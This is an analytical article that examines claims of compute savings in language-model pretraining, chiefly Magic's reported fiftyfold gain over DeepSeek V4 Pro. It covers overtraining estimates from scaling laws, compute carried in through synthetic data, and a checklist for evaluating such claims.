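Data order could account for some of JEST's gain, since the chosen examples change as the model learns. To measure this, a researcher could save the batches from a JEST run, shuffle their order while keeping each batch intact, and train a new model on them. Any remaining advantage over ordinary training would come from selection.

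Researchers have since treated the method largely as a way to transfer knowledge between models. In late 2024, Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues argued that choosing data with a stronger reference model is a form of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Google used this approach in 2025 to improve the smallest SigLIP 2 models.

### Magic's fiftyfold claim

Magic, a company building coding agents, makes the largest recent claim for language models in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about 50 times fewer FLOPs. "Base" means the pretrained model before any fine-tuning.

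Magic trained its latest recipe at four compute budgets, fitted a curve of bits per byte against compute, and found where the curve reached each open model's score. On private program code, a run of 1.58 × 10^23 FLOPs scored 0.202 bits per byte. V4 Pro got the same score with 9.67 × 10^24 FLOPs, or 61x as much compute, while the fitted curve gives a multiplier of 48x. The curve reaches V4 Pro's score within the range of budgets that Magic trained, so the 48x figure doesn't depend on extrapolation.

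The multiplier depends on small differences in score. Ten times more compute lowered the model's score only from 0.202 to 0.194. If V4 Pro had scored about 0.196, 3% lower, the multiplier would have been near 10x, so the open models have to be measured correctly. Magic found problems in some of the software for running them and had another company, Fireworks, check the results.

The tests use three kinds of text that the company kept out of training:

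- code from its own projects and from private projects that it acquired from other startups;
- recent research papers with few citations;
- worked solutions to private mathematics problems, written by the Chinese model Kimi K3 and filtered for correct answers.

The developers dropped any test document that resembled their training data too closely or shared a 96-character passage with it. They also extracted the test text and the training text with different software, because a model can learn the quirks of one program's output. They could not check the tests against the open models' training data, but any overlap would favour the open models. Such checks matter at this scale, and Held reports that Marin removed 13.66 billion tokens of documents from its collection because they overlapped with benchmarks.

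These precautions make memorisation an unlikely explanation. A better fit to the subject more likely explains part of the gap. Magic wants a model for programming and AI research, and its model's advantage over V4 Pro was 120x on computer science papers, 48x on engineering, 29x on physics and 21x on mathematics. The mathematics solutions raise another problem, since a model trained on similar machine-written text would predict them easily. On these solutions, the advantage was 127x over V4 Pro but only 15x over NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

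The company also tested subjects it had given low priority, such as local news, sport and facts about notable people. In all, it fitted curves for 167 subjects and compared its recipe with the best open model on each. A multiplier below one means the open model's recipe is more efficient, and at 0.1x the company's recipe would need ten times the compute. The scale of the chart for local news, world knowledge and law goes down to 0.01x. A developer who wants a general assistant should look at those results before the headline figure, because moving training text from news to code raises the multiplier for code and lowers the one for news.

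In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose predicting whether such a gain will last by comparing the uncurated baseline's loss on its own training text with its loss on the target text. The gains persisted when the two losses clearly differed, but tended to shrink with longer training when the losses were about equal, because curation then mostly helped the model reach the same result sooner. By this reasoning, an advantage on private code could survive in larger runs, because it comes partly from choosing code as the target.

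Loss also doesn't fully predict what the finished model can do. Magic ran a short round of reinforcement learning and tested the models on 400 private competition problems. The model that had matched V4 Pro's loss on code solved 31%, compared with 65% for V4 Pro. The comparison is unfair to Magic's model, since DeepSeek presumably used far more compute for reinforcement learning. Magic's next model, pretrained with ten times as much compute, solved 72%. It used about a sixth of V4 Pro's pretraining compute, so the result supports a large saving in mathematics but doesn't establish a 50x saving.

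The gain comes from what the company calls "tens of changes" to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. It tested each change on three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute and kept those whose fitted curves suggested a benefit at large scale. That is a sound way to choose changes, but the announcement doesn't break down the 48x gain or list data order among the changes. Even if order contributed 1.7x, near the top of what sorting has achieved in controlled tests, it would account for only 14% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

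### How much overtraining could explain

DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, or 675 per active parameter. That is 34 times the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, and Patel and Han estimate that some frontier models are trained at up to 100 times that ratio. Overtraining makes a model's training look inefficient compared with a run designed to minimise training compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28, gives an estimate of the size of this effect. L is the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. For V4 Pro, with 48.9 billion active parameters, the last two terms are 0.094 and 0.067. The least compute that gives the same loss is 7.7 × 10^24 FLOPs, with 104 billion parameters and 12.4 trillion tokens. V4 Pro used 9.7 × 10^24, so by this formula overtraining explains a factor of only 1.3.

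In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the same data and got a different curve:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

In this version, extra text stops helping sooner. The equivalent run that needs the least compute has 173 billion parameters and 3.1 trillion tokens, and overtraining explains a factor of 3.1. Dividing the 48x by each of the two estimates leaves 16x to 38x for everything else. The table repeats the estimate for all four open models that Magic used as baselines.

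| Open model | Tokens per active parameter | Multiplier on code | On research papers | On mathematics solutions | Estimated part due to overtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2,411 | 29x | 24x | 72x | 2.1–6.7x |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 675 | 48x | 45x | 127x | 1.3–3.1x |
| Kimi K2 | 489 | 31x | 41x | 58x | 1.2–2.5x |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 364 | 47x | 35x | 15x | 1.1–2.2x |

Overtraining does not seem to be the main cause. If it were, V4 Flash should have the largest multipliers, but its multiplier is smaller than V4 Pro's on all three tests and is the smallest of the four on code and research papers.

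The estimates assume that the new recipe used the ratio of tokens to parameters that needs the least compute. Magic does not disclose its models' parameter or token counts. If it overtrained too, the factor would be smaller. The formulas also come from dense models with at most 16 billion parameters, whereas V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters in total, according to NVIDIA. A rough rule is to treat such a model as a dense one whose size is the geometric mean of its total and active parameter counts, which is 280 billion for V4 Pro. This adjustment lowers the higher estimate for V4 Pro from 3.1x to 1.4x.

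The opposite error, training models too large for the amount of text, has wasted a similar amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from an older rule that made models too large to the Chinchilla ratio was reducing the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 by 2023.

For DCLM's comparison with Llama 3 8B, the same calculation suggests that the difference in overtraining explains a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 of the 6.6x saving. The remaining 2.5x to 4x is much nearer to the 3x limit on gains from data that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature.

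### Compute borrowed from other models

A dataset can also carry over the benefit of compute spent on another model. DCLM's classifier is tiny and takes almost no compute to run. But its examples of good text came partly from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4, so the documents it selects depend on a model that took a great deal of compute to train.

Synthetic text brings in more compute from outside the training run. Using a 12-billion-parameter model to write 1.9 trillion tokens, the amount of synthetic text in Nemotron-CC, would take 4.6 × 10^22 FLOPs at two operations per parameter for each token, not counting the source documents the model has to read. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about the same, 4.8 × 10^22 FLOPs. If the 12-billion-parameter model had itself been trained on 10 trillion tokens, that training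 would have taken 15 times as much compute as training the smaller model.

A developer who downloads a finished corpus can ignore the compute used to generate it and to train the model that rewrote the text, but someone measuring progress in training methods should count at least the generation. It is harder to decide how much of the rewriter's training to count, but leaving it out can make knowledge transferred from the rewriter look like an improvement in efficiency.

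Rewriting is now common practice. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) calls synthetic data a standard component of training, and DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* describes rephrasing documents as one part of the company's pipeline. Researchers still disagree about why rewriting works. The rewriter may add facts that the original text lacks, or it may only restate the same facts in more varied forms that are easier to learn.

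*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) includes a test designed to limit how much outside knowledge the rewriter could add. The researchers pretrained the rewriter on the same small collection that it would later rewrite, then taught it the task with only 7 million tokens of examples from an outside model. The paper also cites earlier work in which a 3-billion-parameter model benefited from documents written by a generator trained only on that model's corpus. At least some of the benefit therefore seems to come from restating text, but neither experiment shows how much of the gain from a much stronger rewriter comes from restating.

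The distinction matters most to the leading laboratories, because a smaller company can catch up by training on the output of stronger models, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use. Some developers avoid this practice. Microsoft AI (2026) reports training MAI-Thinking-1, which has 35 billion active parameters, without distillation from other companies' models. A saving measured on such a recipe is easier to interpret. Magic states that its reinforcement learning starts directly from the base model without distillation, but does not say how much of the pretraining text came from other models.

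### What developers say about the size of multipliers

Frontier developers seldom publish the savings from individual improvements. The clearest general statement is in a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds compute multipliers, which are often small (about 1.2x), sometimes medium (about 2x) and occasionally very large (about 10x). He guessed that all the improvements together came to about 4x a year, up from 1.68x in an estimate his team published in 2020.

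At 4x a year, a tenfold gain is about 20 months of progress and a 48-fold gain is almost three years. Twenty-one changes worth 1.2x each would compound to 46x, so "tens of changes" could produce a total like Magic's without a single breakthrough. But this requires the gains to multiply fully, and the product of the individual gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured was 2.7 times the true total.

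Magic claims gains of 31x to 58x over Kimi K2 on the three main tests. It calculates much smaller gains over Kimi K2 for two newer models from other developers, 2.5x for Kimi K3 and 3.3x for Meta's Muse Spark. Such a large lead over other well-funded laboratories is possible, but it calls for a breakdown of the changes and an independent test.

### A checklist for a new claim

1. Find the baseline and check whether it is the recipe you would otherwise use. If it is an old dataset, look for a comparison with a current one.
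2. Work out the tokens per parameter on both sides. If the baseline is heavily overtrained, estimate that part of the gap with at least two scaling laws.
3. See whether the multiplier comes from runs that finished their learning-rate decay or from a curve extended beyond them, and how far it moves if the score is off by 1%.
4. Look for results on subjects that the developer did not target, and for scores after fine-tuning.
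5. Add the compute for scoring, trial runs and synthetic text, and note which stronger models helped.
6. Ask for the multiplier at several budgets, since one that shrinks with scale may be gone by the size you need.
7. Credit data order only with what remains when the same documents are shuffled and both runs have a well-tuned learning rate.
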